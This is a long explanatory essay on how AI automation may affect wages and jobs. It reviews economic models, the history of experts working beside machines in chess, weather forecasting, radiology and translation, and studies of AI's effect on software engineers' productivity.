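When AI takes over one task in a job, the worker has more time to do the others well. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. For example, if a worker divides their time equally among five tasks, automating one gives them a quarter more time for each of the other four. If the quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and output is the product of the five qualities, the combined quality of those four tasks is multiplied by 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. Output can therefore rise even if the AI does its task less than half as well as the worker did.

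The next table applies the same formula to better and better machines. It leaves out the cost of renting them and assumes that the company automates the number of tasks that maximizes output.

| Quality of the machine (θ) | Best output with the worker | Output with all five tasks automated | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 405 | 243 | 162 |
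| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 256 |
| 4.5 | 2,050 | 1,845 | 205 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 3,125 | 0 |

The worker adds more as the machine's quality rises to 4, but nothing once it reaches 5, because the machine then does the last task as well as a person who spends the whole day on it. A reader of Imas's essay concluded that white-collar workers may likewise become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose their value. Their pay would give them little warning, just as horses kept their work while engines became nine times better.

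Workers may not receive all this added value as wages. Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise under partial automation, but Gans notes in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat.

The number of tasks in a job also affects whether companies have reason to automate it. Imas imagines a company that would have to spend $10 million to automate one task. The company saves the workers' salaries if that is the last task left to people, but it still needs the workers if 19 others remain. Companies therefore have more reason to automate narrow jobs, such as long-distance truck driving, than varied ones, such as management consulting, which combines analysis and client work. By this reasoning, a technician who runs one kind of laboratory test is more exposed to automation than an engineer who designs, negotiates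 and repairs.

### Weak links in the whole economy

The same reasoning may apply to entire economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the work in an economy. (This is Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, and not the Andy Jones who wrote about horses.) If that work accounts for a share s of the economy's costs and the rest stays as it is, output is multiplied by

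(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value of σ.

| σ | All software (2% of the economy) | All cognitive work (a third) | 95% of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | ×1.01 | ×1.19 | ×3.6 |
| 0.5 | ×1.02 | ×1.5 | ×20 |
| 0.75 | ×1.06 | ×3.4 | ×8,000 |

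With σ at 0.3, free and unlimited software would make the economy about 1% larger. There is some historical evidence for weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year over that period.

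The table is sensitive to σ, which is hard to measure. Tadepalli's central value for research tasks was 0.61, and with that value the 95% column would show a roughly hundredfold gain. The formula also assumes the amount of other work stays the same. If programmers and analysts who lost their jobs retrained as nurses and electricians, output would rise more. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists' and AI executives' forecasts to this belief in weak links.

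Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If automation continues as it has in the past, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than on its present trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve much faster, income becomes infinite around 2060. This explosion happens only when machines take over the last weak links. In the slower version, the first 75 years or so look the same whether people keep a few tasks forever, machines take them all, or the outcome is somewhere in between. So if people remain necessary for a long time, that would be poor evidence that they always will be.

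### New tasks and more customers

In May 2026 Dario Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans replies that lawyers, for example, might have less work, so fewer would be needed. New kinds of work or more demand for the old kind could prevent this.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo provide the usual framework, which Gans summarises. An economy consists of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation displaces people from some tasks, and innovation reinstates people by creating new tasks at which they have the advantage. Suppose all tasks are equally large, people do 70 of 100, and machines take over 20 of those 70. If 20 new tasks then appear that only people can do, people again do 70 tasks, but out of 120, so their share of the work falls from 70% to 58%.

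New work affects pay most when it requires scarce skills. Economists David Autor and Neil Thompson ask whether automation removes the expert or the routine part of an occupation. If software takes over routine bookkeeping, an accounting clerk is left with the difficult cases. Fewer people can do that work, so the occupation may lose workers while its wages rise. If software takes over the difficult part instead, more people can do the job, so the occupation may gain workers while its wages fall.

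Past machines each did one task, and engineers took years to build a machine for the next one. A general-purpose AI may learn a new task about as quickly as people do. Supervising AI agents is the most obvious new task of recent years, and machines already do part of it. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, directed its own subagents when it built an operating system. Reinstatement, in which new tasks create work for people, lasts only while people stay ahead of machines on those tasks, however many there are.

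Demand is easier to put into numbers. Suppose AI makes each worker five times as productive and the price of the product falls to a fifth. The change in sales then depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price.

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Workers needed, if there were 100 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×2.2 | 45 |
| 1 | ×5 | 100 |
| 1.5 | ×11 | 224 |

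Narayanan and Kapoor believe that software belongs in the bottom row. Machines cut employment in farming because people can eat only so much, they argue, but the amount of software has grown a millionfold. The economist James Bessen has argued from the history of textiles, steel and cars that the elasticity of demand changes over time. While a product is expensive, many people who want it can't afford it, so falling prices bring in more buyers and create more jobs. Once most people have enough, further automation cuts jobs. Software may be far from that point, but nobody knows how far.

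High demand also helps workers only if they are needed to produce the extra output. If AI could produce software from start to finish, an eleven-fold rise in sales would require eleven times as much computing but no additional programmers.

### Deciding what to build and answering for it

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that software development will always require people. They divide it into three layers, which are deciding what to build, executing the plan and delivering a result that someone stands behind. AI has compressed execution, they write, which is why agents have multiplied the amount of code far more than the number of finished releases. The other two layers are harder to compress, because deciding means weighing users' needs, the market and the organisation's priorities, and because a human team has to answer for what it delivers. Both require people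 who understand the system deeply.

Some expect people to keep a role however good AI becomes. Once AI can make a decision, they argue, every competitor can use it to do so, and the decision no longer gives any company an edge. People then move to higher-level decisions, and they won't run out of these because software keeps growing more complex.

Their own figure allows a rough test of that last step. A millionfold growth in software over about 75 years is about 20% a year. If the number of decisions grew at that rate, people would keep as many as before only if AI took over no more than about a sixth of them each year. If AI took over half each year, the number would have to double annually. The amount of code is a crude stand-in for the number of decisions, and cheap software may multiply faster than software used to. But even if the number of decisions can grow without limit, it may grow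 too slowly to replace the ones AI takes over. An edge over competitors could also come from better AI or more compute rather than from people.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outer layers have resisted for reasons other than limits on AI's capability. But part of their case depends on such limits. They describe today's AI as so unreliable that a company would threaten its own existence by shipping important code without understanding it, and better AI would change that. Their case is easier to judge if we separate three reasons for keeping a person in the job.

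| Reason | Example | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Only a senior engineer knows why a payment system works as it does | AI that can learn this from records and conversations |
| Law and accountability | A regulator requires a named engineer to approve a medical device | A change in the rules, or an AI supplier that accepts the liability |
| Preference | A client wants to discuss a failure with a person | A change in taste |

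Ability is the least secure of the three. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) writes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Sceptics answer that deciding and checking are also tasks, and that AI is learning them. Greenblatt found that agents already write their own tests and correct their mistakes, which is a kind of checking. Choosing a research direction is harder to learn because results come slowly and are hard to grade, and Anthropic's researchers still do it. This suggests that machines will learn to make major decisions later than they learn to write code, but it isn't a reason to think they never could.

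The law can keep people in a role even when their work costs more than it saves. Suppose a person's check of an AI's work costs $100 and catches every mistake, and a mistake costs the company $20,000. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the check saves $400 on average and the company will pay for it. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, the check saves $20 on average, and the company will drop it unless the law requires it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies can choose to strengthen liability laws and industry regulation. That choice doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes. But competition puts pressure on such rules, because companies and countries that drop the check save money.

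People's preference for work done by other people may be the longest-lasting reason for them to keep a role, but it helps least in technical work, since few buyers of a payment system care who wrote it. The "relational sector" is one candidate for what stays scarce in *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. Charles Jones likewise suggests, in slides for a talk on the same paper, that people may choose to value art, music and sport by other people.

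### An economy in which compute can do everything

Restrepo's 2025 paper assumes that AI does get that far. In its model, a finite amount of compute can replace a person at any kind of work, and the supply of compute grows without limit. The paper distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance, which doesn't.

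Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, because an economy that left some of it to a fixed number of people could not keep growing. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the stock of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before advanced AI, more machines made each worker more productive. In this formula people and machines simply add up, so more compute does nothing for wages. With A set to 1 and H to 100, the economy develops like this:

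| Compute (Q) | Total output | Total wages | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

People still work and earn as much as before, but nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. In the last row, output would fall by only 0.5% if half the workforce stopped working. Supplementary work doesn't change the result, since its wages can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace it.

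Restrepo's figures also suggest how far off this is. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations a second and a person's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Eight billion people would then have 8,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would take 13 to 23 years to match them. The range is very wide, and the brain estimates may be a poor guide to how much computing power a job takes.

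Restrepo also proves that total wages in the model never fall below their level before AI. If they did, workers could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and producing what they used to. The proof assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. If the zone also needs land or electricity, it has to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks that AI would expand the supply of such resources and limit the harm to workers. But Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that wages could fall below what people need to live on.

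A guarantee about total wages doesn't protect any one profession. Restrepo finds that if a shortage of compute delays automation, the change is gradual and people have time to move between tasks. If missing algorithms cause the delay, each breakthrough takes effect immediately. In that case, workers whose tasks AI can't yet do earn large premiums, which disappear once AI can do the last of those tasks. Software and mathematics look closer to this second case because companies in those fields can adopt a new model within days.

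Restrepo answers the argument that people will prefer human workers by asking whether parents would keep a sick child from an excellent AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In the model, enough compute can make up for any such lack. This is persuasive when people want a result, but less so when they specifically want a human, as in a chess tournament. No amount of compute can substitute for the human there, so the model's assumption fails. If people spent a steady share of a growing income on such things, wages' share of income would not fall to zero.

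In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh conclude that the answer depends partly on how complex human tasks can get. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation takes over the simpler ones first. If complexity has no upper limit and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, automation eventually reaches it and wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outruns investment and too many people compete for the remaining tasks.

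### Which assumptions decide the matter

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that there is always a higher-level decision to make amounts to Korinek and Suh's first scenario, and Restrepo's model is a version of the second. The two sides use largely compatible economics but disagree about whether some essential work will stay beyond AI, which depends mostly on whether AI capabilities plateau.

| Reason people might keep technical work | What it requires | Does it need a capability plateau? |
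|---|---|---|
| Comparative advantage, at good wages | Valuable uses for compute grow as fast as its supply | No |
| Bottlenecks | AI stays worse than people at some essential step | Yes, at that step |
| New tasks | People learn new tasks before AI does | Yes, in learning speed |
| Rising demand | Customers buy much more, and people are still needed to make it | Yes, for the second part |
| Accountability | Governments require a responsible person and enforce the rule | No |
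| Preference | Buyers care that a person did the work | No |

AI progress could level off in some skills and not others. AI could keep improving at every task whose results a computer can check and still choose research projects badly, in which case engineers and scientists would keep a role in choosing them. But once AI has learned to choose projects well, people could lose that role, and they would not regain it if progress then leveled off everywhere.

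Part of the dispute is about timing. The Carnegie Endowment sorts opinion on AI and jobs into three groups. The alarmed expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade, the patient expect gradual change over several decades, and the excited expect AI to create more work than it destroys. A patient economist and an alarmed one could both accept all of Restrepo's model and disagree only about how fast compute and algorithms advance.

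The three reasons that don't depend on progress levelling off protect people to different degrees. Scarce compute would keep many people in work, but the price of chips would limit their wages. A rule that a qualified engineer must approve each system would preserve the role of engineer, but the number of engineers needed would depend on how much work each could approve. If each engineer went from approving the work of ten colleagues to approving the work of a thousand agents, very few engineers would be needed to comply with the rule.

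## What happened to experts in fields where machines caught up earlier?

Chess players, weather forecasters, radiologists and translators have all worked for years beside machines that do a central part of their work. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, a review of recent chess research, separate two things that a partnership with a machine can achieve:

augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

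synergy = P(H + A) − max(P(H), P(A))

Suppose a doctor reads 80% of scans correctly, a program reads 90% correctly, and the doctor gets 86% with the program's help. Augmentation, the team's gain over the human alone, is 6 points, so the program makes the doctor better. Synergy, the team's gain over the better of the two working alone, is −4 points, so a hospital that cared only about accuracy would use the program alone. People who say that humans and AI work best together often have evidence only of augmentation. A person who contributes only accuracy is worth including only while synergy is positive.

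### Chess

Programs overtook the best chess players in the early 2000s. In June 2005 the program Hydra won five games and drew one against Michael Adams, the world number seven (Weeks, *The Year 2005 in Review*). A "freestyle" tournament, in which teams could use any mix of people and programs, ended the same month. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs, rated 1685 and 1398, won it with three computers, ahead of teams of strong grandmasters. Without computers, the better amateur could have expected about one point from a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Hear Ye's *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov as writing that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers in this event.

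In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan later compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle events of 2005–2008 with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. He judged the moves against the choices of a stronger program from 2013. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the stronger program's move, whereas two equally good groups would have split those places about evenly. The teams did slightly worse on the average size of their errors, so their lead was smaller than the tournament results suggest.

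Teams of people and chess programs did not keep their advantage. Chow (2010), in *AI in Chess/Kasparov*, wrote that the human contribution "keeps shrinking". The economist Tyler Cowen had used freestyle chess in a book as a model of people working with machines. In Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for* (2013), he asked whether people would soon stop adding anything to these teams. His answer, quoted in Capitalist Imperialist Pig's *Rise of the Machines....Again* (2013), depended on thinking time. People had stopped helping in games of 30 or 60 seconds. In 90-minute games, the best teams were still ahead around 2008, but perhaps not by 2013 or 2014. With a day for each move, people still seemed to help. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best team with a human member came third.

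Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program, provides a longer record. The table shows the share of draws in its world championship finals. The last row comes from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and the rest from the American league CCLA.

| Final | Years | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 26% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43% |
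| 17th | 2002–2007 | 57% |
| 24th | 2009–2012 | 74% |
| 28th | 2013–2017 | 85% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 93% |

The 33rd final had only ten wins, all because one player, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. Ten people share the title. Tani also doubts that 17 qualified players will agree to enter the 35th.

A high share of draws doesn't prove that people add nothing. Perfect play probably leads to a draw, so there would be many draws even if people were still preventing a few mistakes. Leonardo Ljubicic won the 28th final by analysing for two or three hours a day, and according to ChessBase's *A 30 month tournament*, the human factor there "helps to get better results". But if there is almost nothing left to improve, the human contribution hardly matters.

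Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). He used to beat opponents by studying positions that programs misjudged. In one opening, the programs of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame, and Edwards found a different move that won. Neural-network programs corrected most of these misjudgments within about two years. In the 32nd final, Edwards had a long plan that might have beaten Sergey Osipov, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which the rules treat as grounds for a draw. One player seems to have forfeited nearly all of his games, and The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) counts only one ordinary win in the other 120 games, excluding a win that Edwards owed to what must have been an opponent's clerical error.

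A player who helps a program can become a liability as the program improves. Suppose a player overrules the program in 10% of positions. If the player is right in half of those cases and the program in 40%, overruling adds one percentage point to the team's share of best moves. If the program improves until it is right in 80% of the disagreements and the player in 10%, overruling lowers that share by seven points. Ciancarini and Pareschi call such a human an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances left to improve the program's choice and many to spoil it. A sensible player would stop overruling the program, which would bring synergy up to zero but no higher.

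For a while, people found another way to contribute. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, found that success in teams of people and chess programs was unrelated, or even negatively related, to a person's own chess ability. Success depended on skill in tuning and deploying the programs, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *Artificial intelligence both substitutes and complements human capabilities*, which reports data from 3,281 competitions. That fits the amateurs' win in 2005. By Edwards's account, though, most correspondence players can now afford a powerful computer and the same databases, which leaves less to gain from using them well.

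In principle, people may still be able to improve on a superhuman chess program's play by working with it. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) paired Leela, a superhuman program, with Maia, which imitates human players, and found high potential for the pair to outperform either alone. Both partners were programs, however, and a human player might not be able to tell when to trust their own move.

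Professional chess survived the arrival of superhuman computers. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, reports that more people play than ever and that the world championship draws bigger audiences, in person and online. A bigger audience doesn't guarantee that more players earn a living. The work has also changed. The grandmaster Jon Speelman writes for ChessBase that all top players now have excellent software, and that one of their main problems is remembering their analysis at the board. The ideal is to reach a position that you have studied with a computer and your opponent has not. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023), in *Training with AI*, found that players improved when computers replaced scarce human training partners, but did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes.

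### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have had computer help for about half a century. In 1966, when the US weather service began scoring its public forecasts, human forecasters produced the national guidance sent to local offices. Within several years, statistical methods applied to computer models had replaced the human forecasters as its source. Local forecasters still adjusted the guidance, so the service could measure whether their changes improved it by scoring both versions. Huntemann extends this record to 2013 for 79 US weather stations, and the computer guidance kept improving over that period.

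Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014) found that, over two decades, forecasters at the national Weather Prediction Center beat two leading US models by 20–40% at forecasting where an inch or more of rain would fall within a day. The forecasters could compare many models from several countries.

The threat score, a common measure for rain forecasts, can illustrate such a margin. It is the area where heavy rain was correctly forecast divided by the total area where it was forecast, fell, or both. If heavy rain falls on 100 squares of a map and the model predicts 100 squares, 40 of them correctly, the model scores 40/160, or 0.25. A forecaster who moves eight of the wrong squares to the right place scores 48/152, or 0.32, which is 26% better.

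How much forecasters add depends on what they are compared with. Novak and colleagues also found that forecasters did not beat the best guidance made by combining many model runs and statistically correcting their usual errors. So some of what forecasters added was correcting predictable errors, which a program can learn to do. People keep an advantage longest where a model fails in unusual ways. One US model often produced small areas of unrealistically heavy rain, which a forecaster could spot and delete, and models have also had trouble placing thunderstorms.

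These records end in 2013, before weather models trained by machine learning came into use, so they provide little evidence about how much forecasters add today. They suggest that forecasters improved on single models for at least 20 years. This may be partly because a forecaster sees several models at once and can choose between them, even without being able to beat the best one unaided.

### Radiology

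Gans was there in 2016 when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, advised people to stop training radiologists. Gans recalls that Hinton spoke with extraordinary confidence and that neither of the two leading AI researchers on stage with him objected. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis, Fortune reports. On that narrower point, the forecast was reasonable, though progress took longer than he predicted. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI that matches or exceeds doctors' performance.

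The advice about training was bad. An American who began medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist around 2025, in the middle of a shortage. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that the number of active radiologists in the US rose by about 10% in ten years. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites official projections that radiologist employment will grow another 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

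A lack of tools doesn't explain this. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) counts 25 AI radiology products on the US market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the past year. CNN counts 1,357 AI medical devices with US approval, 1,041 of them for radiology.

Herpfer offers a version of the bottleneck argument, in which AI saves doctors time on scans and reports and they spend it on the rest of their work. Demand has also grown, partly because AI made imaging cheaper and faster and partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Fortune (2026) reports that caseloads rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

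These explanations depend on AI having made radiologists faster, but there is little sign that it did. Marit Health's *Radiology shortage AI was supposed to prevent*, a company article, cites a journal study in which the average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day in early 2018 and 49.4 in early 2024. Many products weren't designed to save time. One maker told Issue Number One that it aimed for earlier diagnosis rather than a lighter workload, and some tools will add to the work by finding more to examine.

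The shortage also has a cause unrelated to AI. In 1997, US law froze the number of training places that Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, pays for, and Congress did not meaningfully raise the cap until 2021. Between 2010 and 2025, training places grew 69% across medicine but only 33% in radiology. Radiologists are scarce partly because the country trained too few, so their full employment is weaker evidence about AI than people often claim.

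Radiologists have kept their jobs partly because a licensed doctor has to answer for the diagnosis, however accurate the program is. But their work has not become easier. Jeff Chang, a doctor, told Fortune that radiologists have to read more imaging studies each year for lower payments, and that they burn out.

### Translation

Translators lost work to machines that translated worse than they did. There is no agreed date when machine translation matched people, because two good translators will produce different texts and no simple score can rank them. Google released its translation program as a phone app in 2010, and Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) found in *Lost in translation* that translator employment declined in the parts of the US that used it most. Demand for foreign-language skills in general also fell.

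The underlying paper, by Llanos-Paredes and Frey, compares 695 local labour markets. Translators might have left some areas for unrelated reasons, so the paper also uses an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the program but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. The link between use of the program and translators' jobs remained after this check.

Translators' losses have since deepened. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, after a marked fall in their number over five years. Their typical pay is now consistently below that of the workforce as a whole. The column suggests that imperfect tools may reduce demand for new work and lower its perceived value, even if they don't replace specialists overnight.

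Much of the work left for translators is post-editing, which means correcting machine output. The *Translators' work-related quality of life survey report 2025* (2025) found that translators who did more of it felt less suited to their jobs and thought their pay less fair. Those willing to do it tended to have less than ten years' experience. Newer translators may accept such work because they have fewer clients to choose from, so some of the dissatisfaction could come from their weak position in the market rather than from post-editing itself. Either way, the outcome differs from the bookkeeping example, in which automation removes the routine part of the job and raises the pay of those who remain. In post-editing, the machine does the part that customers used to value, and the translator tidies up the result.

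### People with AI against the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments across many fields that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by about 0.23 standard deviations, or 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points.

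MIT Sloan reports that combinations of people and AI did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI alone, and on tasks that involved creating content. A person who is better at a task is probably also better at noticing when the AI is wrong. When the AI is better, people tend to accept some of its mistakes and reject some of its correct answers, like the chess player who keeps overruling the program.

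Vaccaro and colleagues covered studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all of the systems were far weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, AI has since improved enough that adding a person now makes the result worse on many tasks where it previously didn't. Experiments in which a person sees the AI's suggestion and then decides may also understate what people and AI can do together. Dividing the work between them could do better, as freestyle chess teams did when they chose which programs to consult.

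There has been little follow-up, at least in chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi found that only seven of 84 groups of chess studies from 2023–2026 measured synergy at all, and none of the seven dealt purely with language models. They describe a moving boundary between tasks where a human partner helps and tasks where the stronger partner does at least as well alone. On this view, the 2024 average describes one point in time, and a finding of synergy today could be out of date after the next model.

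### What separates the four fields

| | Chess | Weather | Radiology | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines matched people | About 2002–2005 | By 2013, for corrected rain and temperature forecasts | For many kinds of image, by the mid-2020s | No agreed date |
| Person and machine beat machine alone | For about 8–12 years in 90-minute games, longer in correspondence chess | For at least 20 years against single models | Unclear | Unclear |
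| Effect on people | Large audience, more preparation by computer | Forecasters adjust computer output | More jobs, heavier work | Fewer jobs, lower pay |
| Clear score | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cheaper output raises demand for people | No | Little sign of it | Yes, so far | No, machines meet the new demand |
| Someone must answer for the result | No | Public agencies issue warnings | Yes, a doctor | Seldom |
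| Audience wants a person | Yes | No | Some patients | Seldom |

A clear score helped machines overtake people in chess, but it didn't decide what happened to the players, because spectators pay to watch people compete. Translation has no clear score, yet translators did worst. Job losses didn't begin when machines matched people either, since translators lost work before that point and radiologists gained jobs after it.

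Whether customers can get the machine's output on its own seems to matter more. Anyone can use a free translation without asking a translator, but a patient can't normally get a scan reading without a doctor, so each extra scan takes some of a radiologist's time. Of the two professions, only radiologists saw the rise in demand that economists hope for. A legal requirement helps experts more when it covers the work than when it covers a title. Quebec, for example, reserves the title of certified translator for people who qualify, but that does not oblige companies to hire them.

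### When machines improve in many fields at once

These cases are a biased sample because they include only fields that still have experts to study. Before electronic computers, engineers employed people to do calculations by hand, and that occupation has vanished.

The machines in all four fields were also narrow. A program that finds one kind of abnormality on a scan can't do the doctor's other tasks, and Herpfer's argument holds only until AI can do all of them. A general system that read every type of image, compared it with the patient's history and wrote the report would take over much more of the job than a thousand separate products. The protection that people get from the law and from audiences' preferences would not weaken in the same way, although spectators have limited time and can't support every profession as they support chess.

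Displaced people also had other work to go to. A translator who lost clients could look for another office job that machines had barely affected. If AI improves in law, marketing and programming at the same time, many of those jobs will be under pressure too. Frey and Llanos-Paredes found that demand for language skills fell generally, which is a small example of the effects spreading beyond one occupation.

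The transition could also be much faster. In ordinary-length chess games, people working with programs beat programs alone for roughly 8 to 12 years, from 2005 until some time between 2013 and 2017. If AI in another field improved three times as fast as chess programs did, that advantage would last about three or four years, less than half the time it takes to train a radiologist.

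## How has AI changed the work of software engineers?

Among professions, general-purpose AI has advanced furthest in software engineering, where researchers have also measured its effects in the most detail. Engineers who use AI agents write much more code than before and finish somewhat more software. The number of programming jobs in the United States was still growing in early 2026, but more slowly than before, and beginners were finding it harder to get hired. Models change so quickly that even a careful study may describe tools nobody uses any more, so the date of each result matters.

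### Trials that assign AI at random

METR ran the best-known randomised trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. They chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI tools. Otherwise, developers would have used AI on the tasks that suited it, and METR could not have separated the effect of the tools from the differences between tasks.

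In an update to an earlier study, METR (2026) reports that developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, a difference the commentator Dubach (2026) describes as a 39-point gap in perception.

The slowdown is now weak evidence about AI, because it was measured with early-2025 tools on projects the programmers already knew. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still a reason to doubt surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

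METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. This time the original developers were 18% faster with AI (between 38% faster and 9% slower), and the new ones were 4% faster (between 15% faster and 9% slower). Both ranges include no effect. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

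Some developers refused to take part in the trial, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40, but if the developer withholds the two long tasks, the measured saving is only 10%.

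METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

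METR's later pilot study of two Claude models avoided refusals by giving everyone AI, so it could not compare the results with working without AI. Surveys also avoid refusals, but they depend on people's own estimates. In a May 2026 survey, technical workers told METR (2026) that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. The survey had 349 respondents, according to O'Reilly, a technical publisher. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the spring of 2025, but it studied different people and measured speed rather than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

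### How much of the extra code becomes software

Studies of whole companies can't assign AI at random, but they include far more people. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The records come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, and include code changes, project tasks and calendar meetings.

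Chen and Stratton use a staggered comparison, which relies on firms having adopted AI at different times. Suppose that engineers at firms A and B each submit ten code changes a month, and that A adopts an AI agent in January. By June, engineers at A each submit 14 changes a month, while those at B, which has no agent yet, submit 11. A would probably have seen the same increase of one without the agent, so the agent's estimated effect is three changes a month, or 30%. This assumes that A would have followed the same path as B without AI. Chen and Stratton think the assumption is reasonable because the time a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and pilots has little to do with how fast it is growing.

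The method can give a wrong estimate if the agent's effect grows over time. Suppose B adopts the agent in July and goes from 11 changes to 15 by December, while A, an earlier adopter whose engineers are still learning, goes from 14 to 17. Treating A as if it had not adopted the agent gives an estimated effect of one extra change at B. If the background growth was still one change per half-year, the true effect is three. Newer versions of the method therefore compare each adopter only with firms that have not yet adopted.

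Chen and Stratton looked separately at assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat window, and at agents.

| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +5% | +23% |
| Completed tasks and projects | small, could be zero | small, could be zero |

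All three increases are statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits is significant for assistants. The data rule out a gain of more than 12% in completed work from agents. Larger tasks don't explain this limit, because the average time an engineer would need per task, as predicted by a trained model, did not change.

Chen and Stratton explain the results for agents by pointing to code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it becomes part of the product. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Suppose a change once took six hours to write and two to review and revise. If an engineer with an agent writes 30% more code per hour, the writing takes 4.6 hours. If review and revision then take three hours, the total falls only from 8 hours to 7.6, a gain of 5%. Consistent with this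 explanation, METR found that maintainers rejected roughly half of the AI patches that had passed automated tests.

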